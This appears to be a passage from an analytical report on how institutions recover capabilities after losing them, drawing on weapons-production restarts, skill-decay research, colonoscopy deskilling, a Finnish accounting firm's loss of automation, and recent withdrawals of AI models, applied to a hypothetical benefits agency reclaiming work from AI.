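One factory makes the metal body of a shell, and another fills it with explosive. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the metal parts were limiting output. The Army spent $469 million on a new plant in Mesquite, Texas, that was supposed to supply 30,000 sets of metal parts a month. It opened in 2024 after what Task & Purpose calls rapid-fire contracting, but by March 2026 it had made no parts that met the specification. According to IMPO's *Ammo Factory Fails to Produce Any Shells After $469M Army Investment*, the contractor, a General Dynamics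 company, had tried to adapt machines designed for an older shell. When this failed, the Army ordered the plant to stop, and it stood idle from October 2025 until at least April 2026.

Vandiver (2026) attributes the shortfall largely to this plant, but the plant seems to account for less than half of it. The Army was 64,000 shells a month short of its target. If the Texas plant had worked perfectly and nothing else had changed, output would have been 66,000 a month. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the inspector general expected the Army to reach 71,000 without the plant. That is about twice the March output, so the other factories were also far below their expected production.

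The Army has continued to pay for production capacity. In August 2025 it awarded $635 million for a new artillery complex in Iowa (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). General Dynamics has agreed to put more of its own money into finishing the Texas plant.

### Which steps can overlap

Before a line can deliver anything, a manufacturer needs parts, tooling, people and qualification, meaning the tests and approvals that show that the product and the process meet the standard. Some of this work can go on at the same time:

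| Component | Example of a delay | Can it overlap with the others? |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Raytheon had to redesign obsolete electronics | Yes |
| Tooling | Converted machines in Texas could not make acceptable shells | Yes |
| People | Most Stinger assemblers had retired | Partly, since trainees need equipment and parts to practise on |
| Qualification | The new Stinger detector had to pass its own tests | Mostly not, since there must be something to test |

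As a rough approximation,

reconstitution time = contracting + the longest of parts, tooling and people + qualification + build-up

where build-up is the time from the first acceptable item to the required rate of output. Suppose that contracting takes 1 month, parts 30, tooling 12, training 18, qualification 8 and build-up 6. The total is 45 months. Halving the training time would save nothing, because everyone would still be waiting for parts. Getting the parts in 18 months would save a year, but getting them any faster would save nothing more unless training also became quicker.

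This helps to explain why Raytheon's executives gave different reasons for the same delay. Hayes emphasised the electronics, while Kremer emphasised the factory and training. Missiles with the redesigned detector were due from 2026, the same year as the first replacements, so the redesign may well have been the longest step. However, the Army planned to use up the old detectors first, so the redesign did not necessarily delay every missile.

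In Texas, contracting and construction went quickly, but the plan failed at qualification. Managers could have gotten an earlier warning by making a few trial parts on the converted machines before building a plant around them.

Older restarts took a similar time. In *Reconstituting a Production Capability*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Birkler (1993) collected schedules for seven aircraft and missile programmes that manufacturers had restarted and four that they had only proposed restarting. For major aircraft, the first delivery came about three years after the contract on average. This matches the usual wait for the slowest components, so those components probably determined how long a restart took. Restarting was only one or two years faster than producing the aircraft the first time.

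Long waits are also normal for complex weapons still in production. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* gives manufacturing lead times of 25 to 51 months for missiles such as the Tomahawk. The line's closure therefore probably doesn't account for all of the Stinger's four years.

Recovery also continues after the first delivery. Manufacturers expect the labour in each unit to fall by a fixed percentage whenever the total number built doubles. Birkler found that the first restarted unit took about half as much production labour as the first original unit, so some of the earlier learning had survived. But in 16 of 20 comparisons, it took at least as much labour as the original tenth unit, even though the earlier workforce had often improved far beyond that level. After the restart, production hours fell by about 12% per doubling, compared with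 20% in the original run.

Staff at ammunition plants told Birkler's team about more ordinary obstacles. Nobody was left who had run the line for a 16-inch shell last made in the 1950s. Idle machines broke down when workers switched them on again. Safety rules had changed, new staff needed security clearances, and engineers had sometimes altered a process under a temporary waiver without updating the drawings. A benefits agency could easily have similarly outdated documents if its assessors had worked around a badly written rule for years and never changed the manual.

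### Keeping a line warm

A manufacturer can avoid a restart by continuing to build a few units a year. In *Ending F-22A Production* (2010), RAND compared this "warm" option with closing the line for the F-22, an American stealth fighter, and reopening it after a two-year gap. Each option delivers another 75 aircraft, and the costs are in 2008 dollars:

| Option | Closing, waiting and restarting | Average cost per aircraft | Total |
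|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at 20 a year | $79 million | $173 million | $13.0 billion |
| Build 5 a year for three years, then speed up | $111 million | $213 million | $16.0 billion |
| Close, then restart after two years | $513 million | $227 million | $17.0 billion |

Closing and restarting the line costs $4 billion more than continuing production. Only about a tenth of that difference is the direct cost of closing, waiting and restarting, and most of it comes from building the later aircraft less efficiently. An institution that takes a function back from AI could underestimate the cost if it budgets only for recruitment and training, because its new staff will also work more slowly at first.

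The warm line saves only $1 billion compared with the restart, and only if the Air Force does want the 75 aircraft. If it closes the line and never reopens it, it pays $0.4 billion. If it keeps the line warm for three years and then wants no more, it has bought 15 aircraft for about $3.2 billion at that option's average price. Let *q* be the probability that it will want all 75. The warm line has the lower expected cost when

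16*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) < 17*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is above about 74%. This counts the 15 aircraft as worthless if no more follow. If the Air Force valued them at $2.8 billion or more, the warm line would be the better choice at any probability. A reserve of assessors has the same advantage over a reserve of stored equipment, since the claims they decide to stay in practice are claims that somebody had to decide anyway.

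RAND also asked the main contractors what a two-year gap would do to their suppliers. The contractors expected few suppliers to go out of business, but thought that about 20% were at high risk of problems that could make them unavailable, such as losing skilled workers or facilities. These opinions are second-hand because the contractors did not want RAND to approach the suppliers directly.

Tools are fairly cheap to keep. Graser, Brancato and colleagues (2011) estimated in *Retaining F-22A Tooling* that storing all the government's special F-22 tools would add a one-time cost of $17 million. Rockwell spent about $10 million on storing tools between two versions of its B-1 bomber and estimated that this saved $1 billion. But tools are only part of a restart. When the Air Force later considered building 194 more F-22s, it expected start-up costs of about $9.9 billion over five years, according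 to the military news site TWZ (2018). That total covers more than the 2011 study's $513 million restart estimate, so the difference between them does not measure the cost of waiting longer.

The aircraft makers that Birkler's team consulted also listed what a company should preserve when it closes a line. They considered drawings, test procedures and basic tools essential, but marked a list of key personnel as optional. Raytheon brought back retirees, which suggests that the aircraft makers undervalued the personnel list, at least for work done by hand.

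### What carries over to work without a factory

Unlike a weapons manufacturer, which may have to redesign missile seekers or forge shells, an agency that takes its claims back from an AI needs mostly offices, records and software, and it can buy computers within weeks. It may still have trouble if it has replaced its old case system with one that feeds data to an AI and has no screens for people to read files. Its equivalent of obsolete parts would be training materials that describe repealed rules, or a medical adviser's office that closed when the AI took over.

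Taking a function back from AI depends on people and approval in much the same way as restarting a production line. The invented agency's 18 months of training began with trainees already in class. Suppose instead that the agency closed its training school years ago and needs four months to recruit trainees and, at the same time, six months to rewrite the course. Training then takes 18 months, and the regulator takes another three to approve the new assessors, for a total of 27 months. To have 375 practitioners left for urgent claims in the last month before the recruits start work, the agency would have to begin with about 471 instead of the 435 calculated earlier, not counting anyone set aside to teach.

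Partial recovery is easier for an agency than for a production line, because an assessor who has learned only the simplest type of claim can decide those claims while still training, whereas a missile without a seeker is useless. But qualification may be harder. An inspector can measure a shell and reject it, while two experienced assessors may disagree about a disability claim, and a wrong refusal may be discovered only after an appeal.

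The largest difference is that armies can store what factories make, while an agency cannot decide claims before people file them. The United States gave Ukraine more than 3,000 Stingers from stocks built years earlier, which covered much of the wait for new ones. A reconstitution time of four years may therefore be tolerable for a missile but disastrous for a benefit payment.

Military production restarts also benefit from industries that are still operating. Birkler warned that the results assume a company can hire trained or readily trainable workers, and that restarting might be much less practical if a whole industry declined and its skilled workers dispersed. Raytheon could retrain people who were already making other missiles. If benefits agencies had all delegated at about the same time, they would have no workers already doing similar work to retrain.

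### Restarts that never happened

These cases probably make restarting look easier than it is. A company that reopens a line leaves a contract, a delivery date and often a press release. If officials decide that a restart would take too long, the only record may be an unpublished estimate, and if nobody tries to recover a skill, there is no recovery time to record. Four of Birkler's 11 schedules were proposals, and such plans can slip a long way, as the Stinger's original date of 2023 did. Loidolt (2026), in *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production*, similarly complains that official accounts of the Ukraine effort listed weapons whose output had risen and left out those whose output had stagnated. The failure in Texas is well documented because an inspector general examined it.

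An analyst should therefore treat the three or four years in these examples as typical of restarts that somebody thought worth attempting, not of lost functions in general. The early part of a gap may matter more than its total length. Contractors at a 1992 RAND workshop agreed that nearly all the learning a closed line loses is lost within a year or two. If individual skills fade on a similar schedule, an institution would have to act soon after it delegates the work, while it still employs most of its experts.

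## How fast unused skill declines

The contractors' estimate of a year or two describes whole production lines. The matching figure for people is a *skill half-life*, the time in which unaided performance, or the number of practitioners, falls by half if the rate of loss stays constant. If a share *r* disappears each year,

half-life = ln(½) / ln(1 − *r*)

A loss of 10% a year gives a half-life of about 6.6 years. Without recruits, the hypothetical agency's 400 practitioners would fall to 200 after 6.6 years and 100 after 13.2. A half-life is misleading when the rate of loss changes, as it does in an agency whose practitioners will all retire within ten years.

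Even a correct half-life is not the time an institution has to act, because a practitioner must meet a standard. If someone now performs at level *P* and the standard is *s*, they fall below it after

*t* = half-life × log₂(*P* / *s*)

An assessor who is 25% above the standard and whose skill halves every two years would drop below the standard in less than eight months. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a doctoral dissertation (Tatel, 2023), cites a finding that only 5% of medical students could pass the test again two years after qualifying in first aid and basic life support. These students may similarly have fallen below the pass mark without forgetting 95% of what they knew.

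### What 457 reports on unused skills found

Psychologists usually test people at the end of training and again after a period without using the skill. They express the loss in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores differ. An average trainee who loses one standard deviation falls to a score that about 84% of the group beat at the end of training.

In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles. People lost almost no skill within a day and well over one standard deviation after a year, but the loss did not grow steadily in between. It was 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days and only 0.65 after one to three months. Waiting longer does not restore a skill, so the two groups were probably tested on different kinds of task. Some studies had asked people to memorise nonsense syllables. When Tatel repeated the analysis for physical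 procedures alone, accuracy fell by only 0.13 standard deviations within the first week.

Tatel and his adviser, Phillip Ackerman, later published a much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025). It covers 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement, including medical procedures, sports and military tasks. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed, and 11 for measures that combined the two.

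These figures look like half-lives, but the dissertation fitted a straight line, in which people lose the same amount every month, not the same proportion. The table compares its results for accuracy with a constant-rate decline that has a half-life of 6.5 months:

| Months without use | Training gains left, straight line | Training gains left, constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 73% |
| 6 | 52% | 53% |
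| 9 | 36% | 38% |
| 12 | 20% | 28% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% |

The two are hard to tell apart for nine months and then separate quickly. Tatel also tried fitting curves. They fitted the speed and mixed results no better than a straight line. One curve fitted the accuracy results better, but he rejected it because it implied that unused skill sometimes improves. There is little evidence about the later months. Of the 493 gaps between training and testing in his main analysis, 29 were longer than six months and 14 longer than a year. These results are therefore not a sound basis for predicting the skills of assessors who stopped deciding claims ten years ago.

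The length of the gap also explains only about 5% to 15% of the variation between results. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a smaller meta-analysis of 111 results, found a moderate average loss of 0.38 standard deviations but no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

Forgetting looks much more regular within a single experiment. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, paid volunteers learned to assemble and take apart a mechanical device and returned up to 114 days later. The amount they had learned and the time since they learned it explained 71% of the variation in how much they forgot, though only 31 people supplied usable data. A benefits agency might therefore be able to measure a half-life for its own assessors' skills, at least over a few months, but it can't use one measured in surgeons or typists.

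### The kinds of skill that fade fastest

Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more accuracy than speed (1.02 standard deviations against 0.33) and that skill declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Tatel's monthly rates for accuracy and speed were too close to show a clear difference. Accuracy and speed are also hard to separate because people who feel rusty may work more slowly to avoid mistakes, which makes their accuracy look well preserved and their speed look worse than it is.

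Deciding claims is mental work in which accuracy matters more than speed, and Arthur's results indicate that such skills fade quickly. But most of these studies followed people who had just been trained, and an assessor with ten years' experience may keep more of the skill.

In Tatel's data, accuracy lasted longer on real-world tasks than on laboratory tasks, and generally longer on complex tasks than on simple ones. The real-world tasks were also more complex, so it is unclear whether the setting or the complexity mattered. Accuracy declined about 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform the skill, a large difference compared with the average loss of 0.08 a month. But this comparison is between different studies, and those that allowed some practice may have differed in other ways.

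People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In one of the earliest studies, published in 1906, the psychologist Edgar Swift learned to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained over 11 days. Tatel concludes from this and similar work that the saying "you never forget how to ride a bicycle" describes relearning better than retention, since a returning rider wobbles at first.

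Fast relearning makes decay hard to measure. If a test consists of ten attempts, people may improve during the test, and their average score will then be better than their first attempt. In 378 of the 1,352 results that Tatel coded, people did better after the gap than before it, including 122 cases in which the gap was longer than a week. He suspects that the published rates underestimate the loss of skill. This hardly matters for a planned handback, because the first few attempts can be practice, but when an organization suddenly loses the AI, the first attempts are decisions about real claimants.

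### Forgetting in shipyards and aircraft factories

Economists have estimated forgetting from production records instead of tests. Their usual model treats a firm's experience as a stock:

*E*(*t*) = *λE*(*t* − 1) + *q*(*t*)

where *E* is accumulated experience, *q* is recent output and *λ* is the share of old experience that survives each period. The economists look for the value of *λ* that best explains how much labour each unit took. If labour per unit rises after a slow period, the model tends to attribute the rise to lost experience.

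The best-known case is American shipbuilding in the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that knowledge decayed by 15% to 25% a month, according to kingcnut's blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, which quotes the physicist César Hidalgo. At those rates, half the knowledge would be gone in between ten weeks and a little over four months. Hidalgo gives Peter Thompson's later estimate as 3% to 6% a month, which implies a half-life of 11 to 23 months.

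Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, goes further and says the rate "may well be zero". He built his data from original records in the National Archives, which let him account for changes in the kinds of ship the yards were building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar design will need more labour for a while even if nobody has forgotten anything. The half-life of shipbuilding knowledge could therefore be ten weeks, two years or infinite, depending on the data and the controls used.

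Aircraft production has led to a similar dispute. Lanier Benkard's influential 2000 study found substantial forgetting at Lockheed, which made the L-1011 airliner. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a challenge by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked on costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. They examined costs around strikes, when assembly workers stop practising but managers stay and work on the line. Costs at both companies rose slightly and soon returned to normal. When they added strikes, parts shortages and the removal of parts for grounded aircraft to their model, forgetting explained much less of the extra cost.

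Their argument also applies to the Stinger. Some of the delay came from parts that nobody sold any more, but an economist who saw only Raytheon's output might conclude that the company had forgotten how to build missiles. The argument does not show that forgetting is harmless, though. In a strike, managers retain the knowledge for weeks or months, whereas an agency that delegates its claims may lose its assessors and their managers together.

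### Forgetting and leaving

Production records also fail to distinguish workers who forget from workers who leave. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two using records of ambulance journeys for injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005, which let them link each journey to individual paramedics. Staff turnover and fading skill both weakened the ambulance companies' performance, but turnover had twice the effect.

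The balance would probably be different in a function that AI has taken over. Paramedics who stay in the job keep treating patients, so their skills have little time to fade. Assessors who stay at the agency may spend years without deciding a claim. If *T*₁ is the half-life of the workforce and *T*₂ the half-life of skill among those who remain, the half-life *T* of the agency's total capability is given by

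1/*T* = 1/*T*₁ + 1/*T*₂

With a workforce half-life of 6.6 years and a skill half-life of two years (an invented figure), total capability would halve in about 18 months. Because skill is lost faster than staff, reducing departures from 10% to 5% a year would add only about three months, and the agency would gain more from giving its assessors practice than from persuading them to stay. The survival rate *q* in Gan and Gan's reserve rule must likewise include both kinds of loss.

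### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most discussed evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. Examinations were then randomly assigned, by date, to be done with or without the tool. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

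The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. After adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, nevertheless raises several objections:

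- The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, and it is unclear whether chance assigned every later patient to an examination without AI.
- The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find.
- There were too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately.
- The detection rate was low throughout, so the result may not carry over to the United States, where the target is 35%.

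The later group had more men (45% versus 38%), and men in this study were more likely to have adenomas. This difference between the groups should have raised the detection rate, which weakens the sceptics' case.

The doctors' results with AI are harder to reconcile with the claim that they lost skill. They found adenomas in only 25.3% of these examinations, below their earlier rate without AI, though the difference could be chance. In a review of 44 trials, cited by Zhou, AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. The Polish doctors may have lost so much skill that AI only partly compensated, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, but these are rare, so the study could easily have missed a moderate fall.

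What happened is also hard to describe as disuse, because the doctors still worked unaided almost half the time. In the later period, they performed 648 examinations without AI and 734 with it. If the tool did make them worse, it may have changed their habits more than their knowledge. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less far across colonoscopy videos when a detection system was running. In Margondai and colleagues' terms, that would be a loss of attention, which people can recover within hours, rather than a loss of skill.

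Suppose, though, that the whole fall was lost skill. Detection fell to 79% of its earlier level in three months, and at a constant rate that gives

3 × ln(½) / ln(22.4 / 28.4) ≈ 8.8 months

This half-life of nearly nine months rests on one interval. Two measurements cannot reveal the shape of a decline, and these possibilities fit them equally well:

| If the decline is | Detection at 3 months | At 6 months | At 12 months |
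|---|---|---|---|
| The same proportion each quarter | 22.4% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| The same number of points each quarter | 22.4% | 16.4% | 4.4% |
| A single drop when the AI arrives | 22.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% |

In the last case there is no half-life. Even if the rate is constant, the ends of the confidence interval imply half-lives of about four and a half months and three years. The three months are also debatable, because the average examination in the later period took place only about six weeks after the tool arrived. The forgetting rate that Park and colleagues took from this decline is just as uncertain.

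### Skills that never formed

A half-life applies only to people who once had the skill, and staff who have worked with AI since their first day may never have acquired it. Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) as evidence about how skills form, not about how existing skills deteriorate. In that experiment, AI assistance affected how well people learned a programming library, and the effect depended on how they used the AI.

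An institution that confuses skills its staff have lost with skills they never learned will misjudge how long it needs to recover. Suppose two assessors each score 40 out of 100 on an unaided test. One scored 90 five years ago and may need a few weeks of practice. The other has never scored above 40 and needs most of an 18-month course.

Average scores can also fall even when nobody forgets anything. Suppose the agency starts with 400 assessors who all score 90, and each year replaces the 10% who leave with recruits who have always relied on AI and score 40. After five years the average is about 70. A manager could mistake this for a slow loss of skill and order refresher courses, which would do little for recruits who never learned the skill. To tell the difference, the agency would have to test people without AI when they join and retest the same people later.

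### Rules that already require practice

Aviation regulators have worried for longer than most that automation erodes skills through disuse. In 2013, after noticing an increase in errors by pilots flying manually, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. Gan and Gan also describe simulator research in which airline pilots retained the physical skills of manual flying better than the mental ones. This agrees with Arthur's finding about mental tasks.

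Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total flight experience or time since flight school did. The study was observational, so the link may exist partly because pilots who are good at manual flying choose to do more of it.

American law sets a minimum amount of recent practice for some jobs. An airline pilot may fly a type of aircraft only if they have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type within the past 90 days. Reactor operators must work a set number of shifts each quarter and take an annual test. They must also practise specified abnormal events every year, in a simulator where necessary, because they could work hundreds of routine shifts without facing the emergency for which the plant needs a person.

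Counting how often pilots practice does not measure how well they fly. Three landings also show little about how much of each flight the pilot flew by hand. In 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at manual flying, and that it was not well placed to determine how often they flew manually.

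A practice minimum would be fairly cheap for the agency. If each of its 400 practitioners decided 20 claims a quarter without AI, the work would take 10% of their time, or about $3.2 million a year in pay. Together they would decide 32,000 claims a year, roughly 1% of the caseload. But 20 claims a quarter may not be enough. The Polish doctors did far more unaided work than that and may still have got worse, so the agency would need to copy the reactor operators' annual test as well as their minimum hours.

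## What happened when automation was taken away

In 2015, managers at an accounting firm in Finland replaced the software that handled a complicated part of the work, and the accountants found that they could no longer do it themselves. The firm learned this without testing them. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues describe the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). They came across it by chance while interviewing accountants about automation in general.

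The firm, called AccComp in the papers, has almost 1,000 employees, and its services include keeping accounts for other companies. The 2018 paper draws on 18 interviews with 16 people, and the 2023 paper adds later interviews, for a total of 25. AccComp had used the software for more than a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years, from 2008 to 2015, according to the 2023 paper.

### What the software did

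A company's buildings, machines and vehicles lose value over time, and its accountants record part of that loss each year as a cost called depreciation. A Finnish company can record different amounts in its accounts and for tax, but it must track the difference. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts show depreciation of €10,000 a year, while for tax it deducts 25% of the remaining value, which is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years the totals are €20,000 and €43,750, so the accountants should have recorded a difference of €23,750. A client with thousands of assets needs thousands of these calculations, and the official guidance gives little practical help.

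With the software, an accountant only had to enter each asset's price and depreciation method. The software calculated both sets of figures and filled in a report that looked just like the tax office's form. The software seems to have followed fixed rules instead of learning from examples, so it was simpler than the AI systems institutions use today.

### What the accountants no longer knew

The replacement was a general accounting system with no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the calculations in Excel. Several times they did not know how to calculate or report a depreciation. They also failed to record the differences between the accounts and the tax figures, because the old software had always done it and they did not realise that anyone had to. They could not ask for this feature in the new system either. One accountant recalled that the planners had left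 it out as a "luxury feature".

The mistake came to light when the tax office and clients asked why the balance sheets did not match. Interviewees differed on whether this happened some months or a year after the change. The missing entries covered two years. An institution that takes work back can therefore make errors that its own staff cannot see, just as it can miss an AI's errors.

Some of the accountants had forgotten the work and others had never learned it. One with 15 years at the firm had done it by hand before the software arrived. Another had started at about the time it was introduced, so Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conclude that the software had kept her from learning the skill.

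### Why nobody noticed

The software was almost always right. Neither the auditors nor the tax office complained about its reports. When the tax office asked a question, the software had usually prepared an answer that the accountant could copy. The accountants rarely opened the function that explained its calculations. The supplier updated the software whenever the law changed, so the accountants saw little reason to follow the changes themselves.

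As a precaution, AccComp had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules, attending outside courses and teaching the others. But it only encouraged the others to attend those courses, and it never tested their skills. One of them admitted that she often stopped listening during the internal training because she expected the software to handle any changes. The accountant who taught the others was unhappy about the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards.

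That departure shows a weakness in reserve calculations like Gan and Gan's, which assume that capability shrinks at a steady rate. Losing the system can itself make people leave, because their work suddenly becomes harder and duller. If 26 of the benefits agency's 400 practitioners resigned on hearing that the AI was gone, the agency would have too few people to handle urgent claims on the first day.

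### How the firm recovered

AccComp first hired consultants from the old software's supplier, who traced the missing differences with a spreadsheet and produced correct tax reports. According to one accountant, this saved the firm from sanctions. Clients had already started asking how they could trust the firm's figures.

Meanwhile, the accountants taught themselves. They could still open old client records in the discontinued program, so they compared its results with their own to work out its rules. They read the tax regulations, asked colleagues in other departments and solved difficult cases together. Managers made training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the firm dropped the software.

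Nobody measured the accountants' skills at any stage, so it is uncertain how far they recovered. The evidence comes mostly from the memories of the accountants and their managers, and only three interviewees in the 2018 paper had used both systems. One of them had previously handled fixed assets as a sideline, but now spent most of her time on them and disliked it. The firm later tried to automate the repetitive parts again, this time making sure that its staff understood the work.

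The recovery also had advantages that an agency leaving a modern AI system might lack. The tax rules existed in writing, the old program still opened, and its supplier was willing to help. Working backwards from the outputs of a large AI model would be much harder, because the model may not follow any rule a person could write down.

### Which criteria the firm had met

Managers thought that they were only changing software, so they never planned a handback. For the accountants the change was a sudden loss. If somebody had applied the competing definitions just before the change, the results would probably have been these:

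| Criterion | Had AccComp met it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery takes too long | Yes for its own staff, no if consultants count | Staff needed about two years, but tax reports were due every year |
| Too few practitioners | Probably, within the firm | It relied on one up-to-date expert, who left |
| Work has outgrown the workforce | No | Accountants could do it in Excel, though slowly |
| Reversal costs too much | No | Managers went ahead, without knowing the cost |
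| Decline feeds itself | Only while the software was running | Skills improved once people had to do the work |

The firm would have had the clearest warning from the people criterion, but only if it had counted practitioners instead of job titles. Several employees had fixed-asset accounting among their duties, and clients were paying for their expertise. The head of the unit still knew the work well, so she might have been able to teach it. She was surprised when an accountant, asked where a number came from, could say only that it came from the software's report.

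The political criterion fails in AccComp's case, where managers accepted the reversal because they did not know how expensive it would be. If they had known, they might have kept the software, and an observer might then have classed the function as lost.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also describe a decline that feeds itself. People who rely on automation pay less attention to the work and lose skill, so they find the work harder and rely on the automation more. There is a similar loop in the organisation, because a firm that sees only good results stops enforcing its training rules. Both loops plausibly explain what happened before 2015. Neither includes a point at which skill is too low for practice to help, and at AccComp practice did help.

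### Whether removing the system is enough

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses its title term for the effects an AI system leaves behind after an institution stops using it. One kind is "capability debris", the loss of judgement and expertise. Frimpong argues that organisations often expect these to return naturally, but that removing the system does not restore the human capacity it displaced.

The accountants at AccComp recovered at least part of their lost capability by working at it. The case supports the claim that capability does not return without effort, but it does not show that capability stays lost. Frimpong's *AI Debris* cites the 2018 paper on AccComp on this point, so it is not separate evidence.

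Its two main examples concern other kinds of damage. Amazon abandoned an experimental tool for rating job applicants after finding that it penalised women, but Frimpong acknowledges that there is no independent account of how recruiters worked afterwards. The Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits is much better documented. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and later that year the government had compensated fewer than half of the recognised victims. These harms outlasted the algorithm, but they are not evidence that officials had become worse at assessing claims.

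The Dutch case suggests that taking a function back also involves correcting the records the AI left behind. Frimpong points out that an AI's classifications can remain in an institution's records and influence later decisions. If the benefits agency's AI had marked thousands of honest claimants as suspicious, newly trained assessors would find those marks in the files and might believe them, repeating the AI's mistakes despite their training. The agency would therefore have to allow time to correct the records as well as to train staff.

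### Losing AI for days or weeks

Short interruptions are more common than permanent withdrawals, and an early one occurred in Italy. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

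Some of the programmers may have recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT rather than by readjusting to unaided work, since Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a rise in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks. Their follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and found more mixed results. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, which left little time for programming skills to fade.

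A more recent interruption came with even less warning. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a cybersecurity concern. According to Winnipeg Free Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Anthropic said the order forced it to withdraw both models from all users immediately. Fable 5 was widely available again by 30 June, while Mythos 5 returned only for selected American organisations. Anthropic had released the models just days before the order, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on them. The episode is still good evidence that users can suddenly lose a working model even when its supplier is solvent.

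An institution can get through a short AI outage even if its staff can no longer do the work. The benefits agency receives about 12,000 claims each working day. If its AI failed for two days, 24,000 claims would wait, and the AI could clear them soon after it came back. No claimant would come near the eight-week limit, even if the agency had no practitioners left. An institution can learn whether its staff can take over only by having them decide cases, as in a planned drill.

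### How the Pentagon changed supplier

The largest recent withdrawal of an AI system began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Defense Department insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that most agencies had to stop at once, but the Pentagon was given six months because Claude was already part of military systems.

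The Pentagon started looking for another AI almost immediately. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement that would in effect replace Claude with ChatGPT on classified systems (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In March, the department's chief AI officer said it would need more than a month just to begin the change (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The head of one military contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system would take 12 to 18 months.

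The move went faster than that. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, adds that military users were by then working with newer versions of ChatGPT and with Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Some use of Claude continued into early October, past the end-of-August deadline, according to 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's reporting. The whole change took a little over seven months.

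Very little of the work seems to have gone back to people. The one clear report is Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), in which an unnamed official said that staff were doing some tasks by hand, such as searching large data sets with Excel. That was in March, before the replacements were fully in place. Nobody has published figures for how many tasks were involved or how well people did them.

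The department's reliance on AI may even have grown. Michael called its dependence on a single model a mistake, and his remedy was to have several. Another official told Vincent that staff had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. In Shelby's terms, the Pentagon showed that Claude was substitutable, but this change of supplier did not test whether its analysts could sort satellite images and drone footage without any AI.

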